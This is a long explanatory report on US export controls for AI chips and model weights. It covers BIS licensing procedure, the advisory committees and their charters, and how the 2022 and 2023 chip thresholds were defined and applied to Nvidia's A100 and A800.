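# Independent expert advice on AI export controls and model-weight security

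## What do export-control officials decide about AI, and where do outside experts come in?

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Some controls amount to a ban, but most require the seller to get a government licence to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the President power over these exports and directed him to act mainly through Commerce, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration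 Regulations (EAR), and handles licence applications under them. It relies on people outside government, in chip firms, universities and think tanks, for some of its technical knowledge.

"Export" here also covers a sale from one foreign country to another (a re-export) and the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a deemed export).

AI entered this system mainly through chips. Developers train and run advanced models on large numbers of specialised processors, and the US government wants to keep China from using them to build military systems, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Since October 2022 BIS has widened the controls "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The latest change, the subject of that paper, took effect on 19 November 2026.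 It covers renting chips as well as shipping them, as when a Chinese company that cannot buy the processors uses them over the internet in a third country's data centre.

### Why a file is harder to control than a chip

Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can stop them in transit. BIS can also carry out a post-shipment verification, sending someone to the buyer's premises to check whether the chips are where the exporter said they would be.

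Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough hardware. The owner still has the original after a theft, and inspectors cannot count the copies as they would goods in a warehouse. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, BIS warned cloud companies that weights trained on their machines might end up in a restricted country "due to their digital nature".

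That rule contained the first US control written for model weights. BIS gave them their own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, the code exporters use to find which control applies to an item. The control covered the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that BIS left out models whose weights anyone could download, and also closed models less powerful than the best of those. BIS's *Part 748*, the chapter of the EAR on applications, set out what a developer had to show to have this exemption confirmed. Its model had to have taken fewer operations to train than a model would need to match the best one with published weights, on an average of widely used benchmarks. Checking such a claim requires a good deal of knowledge about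 training runs and what benchmarks measure.

BIS never used the control. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms the removal. The regulations therefore no longer have a classification for model weights.

The government can still restrict a model by other means. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter. People who use a hosted model send it requests and get answers back, but never receive its weights. Compliance was no easier for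 that, because requests can arrive by many routes. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists direct logins, other companies' automated software, and foreign employees of American customers. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. The government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called that concern narrow and no reason for a recall. Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks of joint review, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

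### One application, step by step

Suppose Northfield, a fictional server maker in Texas, wants to sell 100 servers to Selat, a fictional data-centre company in Malaysia. Each server holds eight chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200.

Northfield first has to classify the servers. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The classification depends largely on a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 per chip. At that rate, one of Northfield's servers comes to 128,000 and the whole order to 12.8 million. In instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, BIS encourages applicants to show this calculation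 chip by chip in a letter of explanation. If Northfield is unsure of the code, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to reply, but Northfield must propose a code and defend it on technical grounds. The officer who checks the proposal needs to be able to read a chip's specifications and notice when a product is suspiciously close to a limit.

The next question is whether Northfield needs a licence, and in this case the destination, Malaysia, determines the answer. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send such servers to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that exempt shipments must be reported monthly.

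A separate control requires exporters to get a licence, wherever the data centre is, if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another listed country, or to their subsidiaries. Suppose Selat plans to rent half the new servers, 6.4 million TPP, to the subsidiary of a Chinese group. That is under the limit, but the same tenant already rents 6.4 million TPP at Selat's other site, and BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as one. Whether the two sites are linked is a question about network engineering. The tenant may also say it only runs product recommendations for an online shop, a use the control exempts. Someone then has to judge whether a cluster of that size and design makes sense for that purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the records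 BIS expects an exporter to keep on a data centre's customer checks. If a data centre will not supply the information, that is a red flag the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

BIS can also require one company to get a licence for a given export without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022 before it issued that October's rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had much the same effect, though the press accounts do not call it an is-informed letter.

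Northfield now files its application, and a BIS licensing officer reviews it and prepares the decision. *Part 750*, the EAR chapter on processing applications, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the classification, ask for missing papers and then approve the application, say that it intends to refuse it, send it back or refer it to other departments. It may order a check on the buyer before deciding. At this stage the officer has to weigh intelligence about Selat's owners against the technical claims in the file, and judge whether a company with this much power and cooling has a use for 800 chips.

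The departments of Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a wider range of issues, including human rights and sanctions. A department that recommends refusal must cite its legal basis, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. The reviewers may not have the whole file. Officials told GAO that BIS keeps relevant documents in several systems, some hard to access, and that departments had at times recommended refusal just to trigger a dispute in which everyone would see the information.

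If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides after hearing the recommendations. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Review Board decide by majority vote, and each appeal must come from an official senior to the routine reviewer. A technical disagreement can go through every level, although officials at each successive level have less time for technical detail. The time limits for all the steps add up to 90 days, by which point the regulations require a case to be resolved or referred to the President, although the clock stops for some checks and negotiations.

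Finally, BIS approves the application, refuses it or returns it without action. Before refusing, it must tell Northfield its reasons, as far as national security allows, and what changes might make approval possible. Northfield then has 20 days to respond. An approval covers only the items, parties and use that Northfield described.

The licence will probably carry conditions too. Officials might cap the share of computing that goes to the Chinese-owned tenant or require Selat to keep usage logs. Someone has to work out whether the logs would reveal a breach and whether Selat could falsify them. Departments take these conditions seriously. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had dropped conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and replied that the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or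 had no bearing on the sale. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions, and Commerce agreed.

### Rules, licences and security conditions

Northfield's case involves three kinds of decision, which call for different knowledge. When BIS writes a rule, it sets limits that apply to everyone, such as a threshold of 12 million TPP rather than 6 million, or five more countries rather than ten. To do that, it has to estimate what a given amount of computing lets a developer do and guess how buyers will respond. A licence decision concerns one transaction, and the hard part is often judging the buyer. Security conditions apply after approval, so they call for experts who know how people steal or hide things.

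Officials may write security conditions into a single licence or into a rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened a path for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to go to China and Macau. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that an independent third party in the United States had tested the product's performance and that the recipient had shown "sufficient" security procedures, a standard that leaves a lot to judgment.

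In practice, BIS does not always control what goes into a rule. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. An expert who had spent months persuading BIS's engineers might not have reached the people who decided what the rule contained.

### Five channels for outside expertise

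Outside experts reach these decisions in five main ways:

- Official committees: members appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, unpaid and drawn from industry and government, advise BIS on technical limits and on how it runs the controls, as BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* describes.
- Published research and public comments: anyone may publish an analysis or answer a call for comments, such as the one open until 19 January 2027 on the November rule.
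- Testing or assessment by third parties: a laboratory or security firm examines a chip, a model or a site and reports what it finds.
- Training: specialists teach licensing officers how the technology works and what evasion looks like.
- Secondment: an outside expert takes a temporary post inside government.

Research and comments are better suited to rules than to licence decisions, because a proposed threshold is public and outsiders can test it. Licence applications are confidential unless the Secretary or Under Secretary approves their release, so a professor who specialises in data-centre networks will normally never hear of Selat. Her knowledge can inform the decision only if the licensing officer already has it, from training or from a seconded colleague, or if BIS asks for it. Confidentiality also makes experts' influence hard to trace afterwards.

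None of these channels gives an adviser the power to decide. The regulations leave decisions to BIS, the reviewing departments and, in the last resort, the President. Despite its name, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy consists of government officials who vote on disputed licences, and it is separate from the committees of outside experts. Secondment comes closest to giving an expert that power, because the expert does an official's work during the posting, but the authority the expert exercises belongs to the post.

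### Independent of whom?

People on all sides call such experts "independent", but they mean different things by it. GAO writes that each department makes an "independent recommendation" on a licence, which means only that Defense does not take its view from Commerce. Outside advisers can be independent in at least three senses, because they may be independent of the government making the decision, of the firms the decision regulates, or of whoever pays for the work.

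An expert or organization can easily be independent in one respect but not in another. An engineer from a chip company who sits on a BIS committee does not work for the government, but her employer may gain or lose from the limit she helps to set. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic lists among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, is separate from Anthropic and the US government but is part of the UK government. A university group may answer to neither officials nor industry and still depend on a donor with firm views about China or AI. A testing laboratory with no stake in any chip maker is still usually paid by the exporter whose chips it tests.

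## What can the official advisory committees do?

The technical advisory committees (TACs) are the most formal of the five channels. Their members meet officials several times a year and, unlike outside researchers, get a closed meeting while the rules are still being worked out.

### From a producers' right to an order from Congress

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, companies that made a controlled product could ask the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee on it. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730* of the EAR requires that the product raise difficult questions, for instance about its technology or who else in the world sells it, and that a "substantial segment" of the industry want a committee. That generally means 30 per cent of US producers, at least three producers with 30 per cent of output between them, or 20 per cent of producers with 20 per cent of output. If a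 request meets these conditions, the regulation commits BIS to setting up the committee and using it. Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018 but kept its regulations in force, and CustomsMobile's copy of August 2026 still contains the rules on choosing members and filing charters.

A committee of producers can tell BIS what a machine does and whether a foreign rival already sells one, but it is less useful for technology that nobody sells yet. In 2008 BIS therefore created the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, with 23 members, about half of them from universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) asked it to identify emerging technologies, rank controls by their importance to national security and consider how the controls affected research. BIS attributed the idea for the committee to public comments, a presidential directive and a report from an earlier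 advisory group, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee. So BIS has acknowledged at least once that a committee's advice influenced one of its decisions.

Ten years later, Congress took the choice away from BIS when the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required an Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC), the committee that deals with AI. Commerce picks ETTAC's members and can dismiss them, but only Congress can remove the requirement to have the committee. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8284, would add a provision on technical advisory committees to the Act.

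### The ETTAC charter, clause by clause

An official committee needs a charter before it can meet. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* of June 2024 expired after two years, on 21 June 2026. BIS filed the current charter, its *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* of August 2026, on 6 August, and it also lasts two years. Unless BIS extended the 2024 charter by some other means, the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) had no valid charter for about six weeks.

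**Purpose.** ETTAC advises on emerging and "foundational" technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years, and on how government departments identify them. The 2024 charter also covered foreign ownership of technology, ways companies hide who owns them or get round the controls, the EAR's effect on research, revisions to the control list, and new regulations. The new charter drops these topics and refers instead to the general policies in the 2018 Act. Those policies are broad enough to cover most of the old topics, so officials have more freedom to decide what to ask about.

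The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) can have up to 50 members. The limit in 2024 was 40, but it didn't count government employees and the new one does, so there may be no more room for outsiders than before. The limit has hardly mattered, since BIS's page for the committee listed only ten members in March 2026, three of them professors of computer science. The Secretary of Commerce can remove any member at will. Industry members have to leave after four years in a row, and anyone who misses four consecutive meetings loses their seat. Members elect the chair, although the new charter lets the Secretary and the Under Secretary suggest candidates.

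The membership criteria have also changed. In 2024 BIS wanted leading scientists and engineers working as researchers or managing programmes. The current charter also allows for expertise in export controls, national security policy or the defence industry, so a former official or a think-tank analyst could now qualify. It no longer has the 2024 ban on registered foreign agents and people representing companies that a foreign government controls, though the clearance rules may still keep most of them out.

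Members used to only have to be eligible for a Secret clearance. They must now hold or obtain one of two much higher clearances. One is Top Secret with access to "sensitive compartmented information" (TS/SCI), which covers material such as intelligence sources and methods. The other is the Energy Department's Q clearance, which covers nuclear weapons secrets. Anyone still waiting for a clearance can join discussions that are unclassified or that their existing clearance allows.

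A committee that can see intelligence on how Chinese buyers get hold of chips can better judge whether a new limit would stop them. But requiring members to have security clearances shrinks the pool of candidates. TAC members already have to be US citizens, which rules out many of the people who do AI research in American universities, and a citizen who has never worked on defence projects may not want to go through a long background check for an unpaid post.

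Committee members must sign a nondisclosure agreement covering "controlled unclassified information", meaning material that is not secret but that the government still restricts, and anything else that is not public. The 2024 charter had no such clause, but in 2025 BIS asked members to renew nondisclosure agreements that committee work had traditionally required, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns*. A member who mentions the committee in public must also say that the views are their own. Since August 2026 this rule has applied to statements members make as part of their jobs as well as personal ones.

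**Money and staff.** BIS budgets $27,498 a year for ETTAC, or about $550 for each of its 50 seats, down from $43,367 in 2024. Both totals include 0.3 of a staff year, or roughly fifteen weeks. None of the money goes to members, who pay for their own travel. The EAR would let Commerce reimburse them, but the committee's charter rules it out. A chip company can easily pay for a flight to Washington, while a professor may have to use a research grant. Fifteen weeks of staff time covers notices, minutes and clearance paperwork but leaves little for analysis, so members or other parts of BIS have to do any modelling of a proposed chip limit's effects.

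ETTAC members cannot formally take up a question if BIS does not want them to, because a full-time BIS employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting and approves every agenda. The officer must attend each meeting, can end it if that is in the public interest, and chairs it if the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration asks. FACA requires a federal officer for all advisory committees, so this restriction is not specific to ETTAC.

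**Subcommittees.** The Assistant Secretary can form subcommittees from the committee's members and must approve who joins them. A subcommittee reports to the full committee and may not give advice or written work to anyone else, including the department. The 2024 rule was nearly the same, but it only barred subcommittees from reporting directly to the agency.

The committee's advice goes through the Assistant Secretary to the Under Secretary, who runs BIS. In 2024 it went only to the Assistant Secretary. The chair writes an annual report with a summary of the committee's recommendations. Under the 2024 charter, the committee's findings also had to appear in the Secretary's annual report to Congress. The new charter omits this requirement, but it still applies if, as the old charter stated, the 2018 Act imposes it.

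Suppose an ETTAC member who designs data-centre networks thinks BIS defined "linked" data centres too narrowly in its November 2026 rule, because tenants can split a training run between sites that don't count as linked. She can ask to put this on the agenda, but the federal officer can refuse. If he agrees, she may have to wait up to 120 days, the longest gap between meetings expected under the charter. Three colleagues on a subcommittee could write a paper with her, but they would have to take it to the full committee before BIS could receive it. If the committee adopts the paper, it goes through the Assistant Secretary to the Under Secretary. The charter does not require either of them to reply, and if they do nothing, she still cannot publish anything that draws on what she learned in the closed sessions.

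### What the public may see

FACA, which Congress passed in 1972, normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and let people read their papers. The 2018 Act exempts ETTAC from several of FACA's requirements. The committees that BIS set up under the older procedure must meet all of them.

| Duty under FACA | ETTAC | Older committees, such as Information Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Announce meetings in advance | Applies | Applies |
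| Have a federal officer approve agendas and attend | Applies | Applies |
| Keep minutes | Applies | Applies |
| Meet in public unless an official closes the session on legal grounds | Does not apply | Applies |
| Let the public attend, speak or submit statements | Does not apply | Applies |
| Let the public inspect records | Does not apply | Applies |
| Make transcripts available | Does not apply | Applies |
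| Send reports to the Library of Congress | Does not apply | Applies |
| End after two years unless renewed | Does not apply, but the charter sets the same limit | Applies |

BIS has to announce ETTAC's meetings and keep minutes, but it does not have to let anyone watch the meetings or read the minutes.

BIS has not fully used this freedom. For a meeting on 2 June 2026, it followed the ordinary FACA procedure, in which an official formally closes part of a meeting and gives the legal grounds. *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee* (2026), BIS's notice of the meeting, cites two grounds, protecting trade secrets and avoiding early disclosure that would frustrate a planned government action. BIS kept a short session open to the public, though the law did not require it.

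### The committee for chips

The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them. BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* page lists its areas as electronics, computers and telecommunications, the categories that include 3A090 and 4A090. BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) allows it up to 60 members, who need only be able to qualify for a Secret clearance, and gives it $53,182 a year and the same 0.3 of a staff year as ETTAC. Its subjects are closer to BIS's daily work than ETTAC's and include technical specifications, licensing procedures and the availability of equivalent foreign products. Foreign availability can determine whether a control is worth having, since a limit on American chips achieves little if the buyer can get similar ones elsewhere.

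It is unclear whether ISTAC still exists. In March 2026 its page had "Coming soon" in place of members' names. At the end of May BIS still listed six committees, including ISTAC. By late November it listed only two, ETTAC and a new Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee, which is to suggest ways to simplify the rules. The list does not include a reason for the change. ISTAC's charter runs until June 2027 unless the government ends it early, and under the EAR, BIS can end a TAC only after consulting that committee.

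The Trump administration has closed many advisory committees elsewhere in government, including more than 100 science committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in KMUW's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House told the broadcaster that the committees were redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Axes 14 Advisory Committees in Streamlining Move* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department ended 14 in June 2025. The five missing from BIS's list may have been among them, or BIS may have merged their work into ETTAC. The missing committees were the ones that had to meet all of FACA's openness requirements. Of the two that remain, ETTAC is exempt from most of those requirements, and BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* page still listed the charter and members as "Coming soon" in August 2026.

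The Subcommittee on Export Administration (PECSEA) could in principle advise at a higher level. It dates from 1976 and is part of the President's Export Council, which advises the President on trade. WorldECR's *BIS announces revival of PECSEA, the presidential advisory body on export controls* reports that BIS was reviving the subcommittee and had called for nominations. WorldECR dates the notice to 9 January without giving the year, but the notice refers to the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018, so it cannot be earlier than 2019. It is unclear whether PECSEA has met since then. BIS's 2025 meeting calendar does not list it, but that calendar covers only the TACs.

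### The 36-second meeting

Until the summer of 2025, the committees usually opened their meetings with a public session, where trade lawyers, freight companies and anyone else interested could listen to staff from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ask them questions. BIS set aside an hour for this at ISTAC's April 2025 meeting, and some sessions lasted several hours.

The Regulations and Procedures committee's public session on 9 September 2025 lasted 36 seconds. BIS's page *Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee (RPTAC)* lists the practical subjects the committee advises on, including licensing procedures and new regulations, so exporters had more reason to attend its meetings than those of the other committees. Export Compliance Daily found that the public part of each of the last five TAC meetings had lasted less than a minute, with every phone line muted.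 Judging by BIS's calendar, those five included the August meetings of ETTAC and ISTAC. BIS had told some members that it planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes and hold them only online, and that officials would need approval from senior leaders before giving any update.

Lawyers complained that they could no longer find out what the rules meant. Matthew Borman, who had been a senior BIS official until earlier that year, said the sessions let staff hear from companies with no seat on a committee. Apart from written comments on rules, he said, staff had no other regular way to hear from them. Another former official remembered two freight forwarders who had called in with useful suggestions. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who had spoken at the meetings, was less sure what they had achieved. She said senior leaders rarely came and it was unclear whether BIS acted on what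 it heard. She would have accepted more closed sessions if decision-makers were going to attend, but she saw no sign that they would.

BIS did not answer the publication's questions, so its reasons can only be inferred. The government was negotiating a trade deal with Beijing at the time. In March Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, had told staff to limit their conversations with companies. At a public session in June, a BIS employee mentioned that the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that exporters generally need a licence to supply. People in the industry thought that remark led to the restrictions. BIS later issued such a rule, which Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe as extending licence requirements to foreign affiliates at least half owned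 by listed parties. They also report that BIS had cut back communication between its staff and industry generally.

Companies targeted by such a rule can use advance notice to stock up or rearrange their ownership before it takes effect, so there is good reason to stop officials from discussing unfinished rules in public. That does not explain why BIS muted the audience, since officials reveal nothing by listening to a question and declining to answer it.

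Several former officials doubted that the muting was lawful. BIS's notices had said the public could make oral statements, and the EAR require a committee to grant requests to speak if there is time. A 36-second session leaves no time for statements, but BIS decides how long the session lasts. The legal objection is stronger for the Regulations and Procedures committee than for ETTAC, because only ETTAC is exempt from the duty to let the public take part.

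BIS cancelled all seven advisory committee meetings it had scheduled for October to December 2025. Much of the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November, which could explain six of the cancellations but not the last, on 9 December. ETTAC had met on 1 August. If it did not meet again until June 2026, the gap was about ten months, compared with the 120 days in its charter.

BIS scheduled 15 minutes of that June meeting for the public, from 9:00 to 9:15 a.m., followed by a closed session of up to six and a half hours. People could attend in person if they registered, and could speak if time allowed. The notice contradicted itself on virtual attendance, saying there was no such option but also giving a deadline for people who wanted it. Anyone could also send a written statement, and a company could mark its statement confidential so that members would discuss it only in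 the closed session. A confidential statement may be more useful than speaking for a company with sensitive sales figures, but it doesn't help a small exporter who wants to hear how BIS reads a rule.

In the notice, BIS also encouraged participants in the closed session to name emerging technologies that "are not currently controlled, but should be". The notice included no similar request to name controls that had stopped working or did more harm than good.

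### Looking for a recommendation on AI

ETTAC's page describes the committee's purpose and membership but lists no recommendations on AI chips or model weights, and no replies from BIS. BIS's *TAC Meeting Schedule* (2025) shows that the agency posted minutes for ETTAC's meeting of 10 March 2025, though it had no duty to do so. There is still no published AI recommendation that an outsider could trace from the committee to a rule.

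The closest thing to a traceable request came from the audience. At the June 2025 Regulations and Procedures meeting, Laird urged BIS to replace or officially revoke the unenforced AI diffusion rule because the delay left chip companies unsure how to plan. She never heard back. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that the rule still had not been repealed a year later. The repeal came seventeen months after she spoke.

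BIS did what Laird had asked, but there is no evidence that it did so because of her. It had announced its decision to rescind the rule a month before the meeting, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the repeal as putting that announcement into law. Other companies and lawyers had the same complaint. Her request can be examined only because she made it in an open session and a reporter wrote it down. If an ETTAC member had made the same request in a closed session, there might be nothing to compare with the rule.

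This makes it very hard for outsiders to judge the committees' work on AI. They cannot tell whether ETTAC proposed the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, argued for half that, or never discussed it. They also cannot tell whether members warned BIS about tenants splitting their work between unlinked data centres. If members did and BIS went ahead regardless, the fault lies with how officials use advice. If nobody raised the problem, the committee may lack the right people, or the subject may never have reached the agenda.

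A request under the Freedom of Information Act might produce an annual report, but the government can withhold classified material and advice that officials received before making a decision, which together cover most of what ETTAC is meant to produce. Nondisclosure agreements also stop the members from telling anyone what they recommended.

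## How does outside research reach a chip rule?

The advisory committees work mostly behind closed doors, so their influence is hard to trace. The influence of published research should be easier to trace because anyone can compare a paper with the rule that followed, but much of what happens in between is also private.

Suppose a university group publishes a paper showing that chips with slow connections train large AI models almost as well as chips with fast ones. The group can brief officials, usually in private, and doesn't have to start with BIS. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, six other departments, including Defense, Energy and the Treasury, review drafts of the chip rules. Any of them might pass the finding on to BIS. A member of the group may testify to Congress, which puts the finding on the record and gives legislators a reason to press BIS about it.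 She can also submit a comment when BIS asks for them, or she might take a government post and help write the rule herself.

In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They wanted the United States and its allies to restrict the machines used to make chips, so that China would keep relying on imports and the allies could refuse to sell chips to particular dangerous users. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in March 2021 to work on technology and national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began developing its first AI chip rule in spring 2022, and its officials told the Government Accountability Office that they had drawn on information received from the National Security Council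 that January. The timing is consistent with CSET's research being part of that information, but doesn't show that it was. BIS also went further than Khan and Flynn had proposed by restricting sales of the most powerful chips to the whole of China.

Comments leave a better record, though they usually arrive too late for the rule they address. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its 2022 and 2023 chip rules as "interim final" rules, which can take effect before the public has commented, so a comment can only change the next version. The first parts of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect on 7 October 2022. At a public briefing six days later, BIS (2022) said it had already received more than 100 written questions. It extended the comment period beyond the original 12 December deadline and released its revision in October 2023.

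BIS received 43 comments on the chip controls, sorted them into 78 topics, and answered them in that revision, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Some commenters said BIS should have consulted industry properly first. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, but that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. The replies do not name the commenters, but a patient reader can match many of them to the submissions on the government's website. Companies may also file a confidential version, and the public then sees only a redacted copy.

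### What the first rule measured

BIS officials told GAO that they consulted experts in other departments and in companies to set the technical limits in the chip rules. They also cited public comments on emerging technologies that BIS had collected in 2018, and said they had asked the Information Systems committee (ISTAC) about avoiding market disruption. GAO's account of the drafting names no think tank or university.

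Under the 2022 rule, a chip came under ECCN 3A090 only if it met two tests. For the processing test, an exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the length, in bits, of the numbers it was processing. The result had to be 4,800 or more. A chip processes short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length makes chips comparable even when their speeds are measured at different lengths. In the rule, BIS gave the example of 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TOPS at 16 bits, which both come to 4,800.

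The other test was for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep sending each other intermediate results, so a chip with slow connections spends more of its time waiting.

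Nvidia's A100 met both tests. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 TOPS at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, and its ordinary connection to the server adds about 64. BIS's limits are so close to these figures that the drafters probably had the A100 in mind, though 3A090 does not name it. If they did, Nvidia's data sheet may have been their most important source for the limits.

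For the A800, Nvidia kept the A100's processor and cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second. The server connection brought the total to about 464, well under the limit. Because a chip had to meet both tests, 3A090 did not cover the A800, and Nvidia could sell it in China without the licence the A100 needed. Nvidia made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800, by cutting the links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800's processing score was three times the A100's. BIS and an industry association told GAO that companies had redesigned chips to fall just below the limits.

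### What the second rule measured

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test from 3A090 and introduced two new measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the old processing score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what it does when training a model. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations on their data sheets. The A100 can do 156 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as its old score.

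If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. Manufacturers often also advertise a higher speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data. Using that figure would have doubled the A100's score, but exporters must ignore it, as they had to under the 2022 rule.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres:

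Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area used to calculate density includes only silicon that does the processing and has "non-planar" transistors, the raised kind used in modern chips. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The A100's die is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04.

A chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also does so if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Applied to the two Nvidia chips, the tests give these results:

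| Test | Limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: bit length × TOPS | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| 2022: interconnect (GB per second) | 600 | about 664 | about 464 |
| **2022: controlled under 3A090?** | Both tests | **Yes** | **No** |
| 2023: TPP | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| 2023: performance density, if TPP is at least 1,600 | 5.92 | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| **2023: controlled under 3A090.a?** | Either test | **Yes** | **Yes** |

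The A800's processing score was the same under both rules. The second rule covered the chip because BIS had removed the one criterion it did not meet.

The TPP threshold alone would have covered the A800. BIS added a density threshold to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would not need one, because its TPP of 1,248 is below the minimum of 1,600, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

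BIS also created a lower category, 3A090.b, for less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. Exporters could sell these to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. Exporters of powerful chips not meant for data centres could use the same procedure. By late 2024 BIS had received 66 notifications in all, according to GAO.

Chipmakers could still design around the limits. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,350 on 800 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 2.9, which puts it outside both categories. Neither measure includes memory speed, which largely determines how fast a trained model can answer its users.

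### Whom BIS credited

The strongest evidence that outsiders influenced a rule is BIS crediting them in the rule itself. An official's later acknowledgement is weaker, because it is often vague about who contributed what. A mere resemblance between a proposal and a rule is weaker still, since officials may have had the same idea themselves.

In the 2023 rule, BIS most clearly credits outside commenters for improvements to its legal drafting. In 2022 BIS had required licences for anything elsewhere on its control list that matched the performance of a 3A090 chip, without saying which entries it meant. Several commenters told BIS that their compliance systems could not handle this. BIS agreed, named nine entries and added a paragraph to each for the affected products. Another commenter noticed that BIS had accidentally required licences to send some computer technology to every country except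 Canada, and BIS corrected the mistake.

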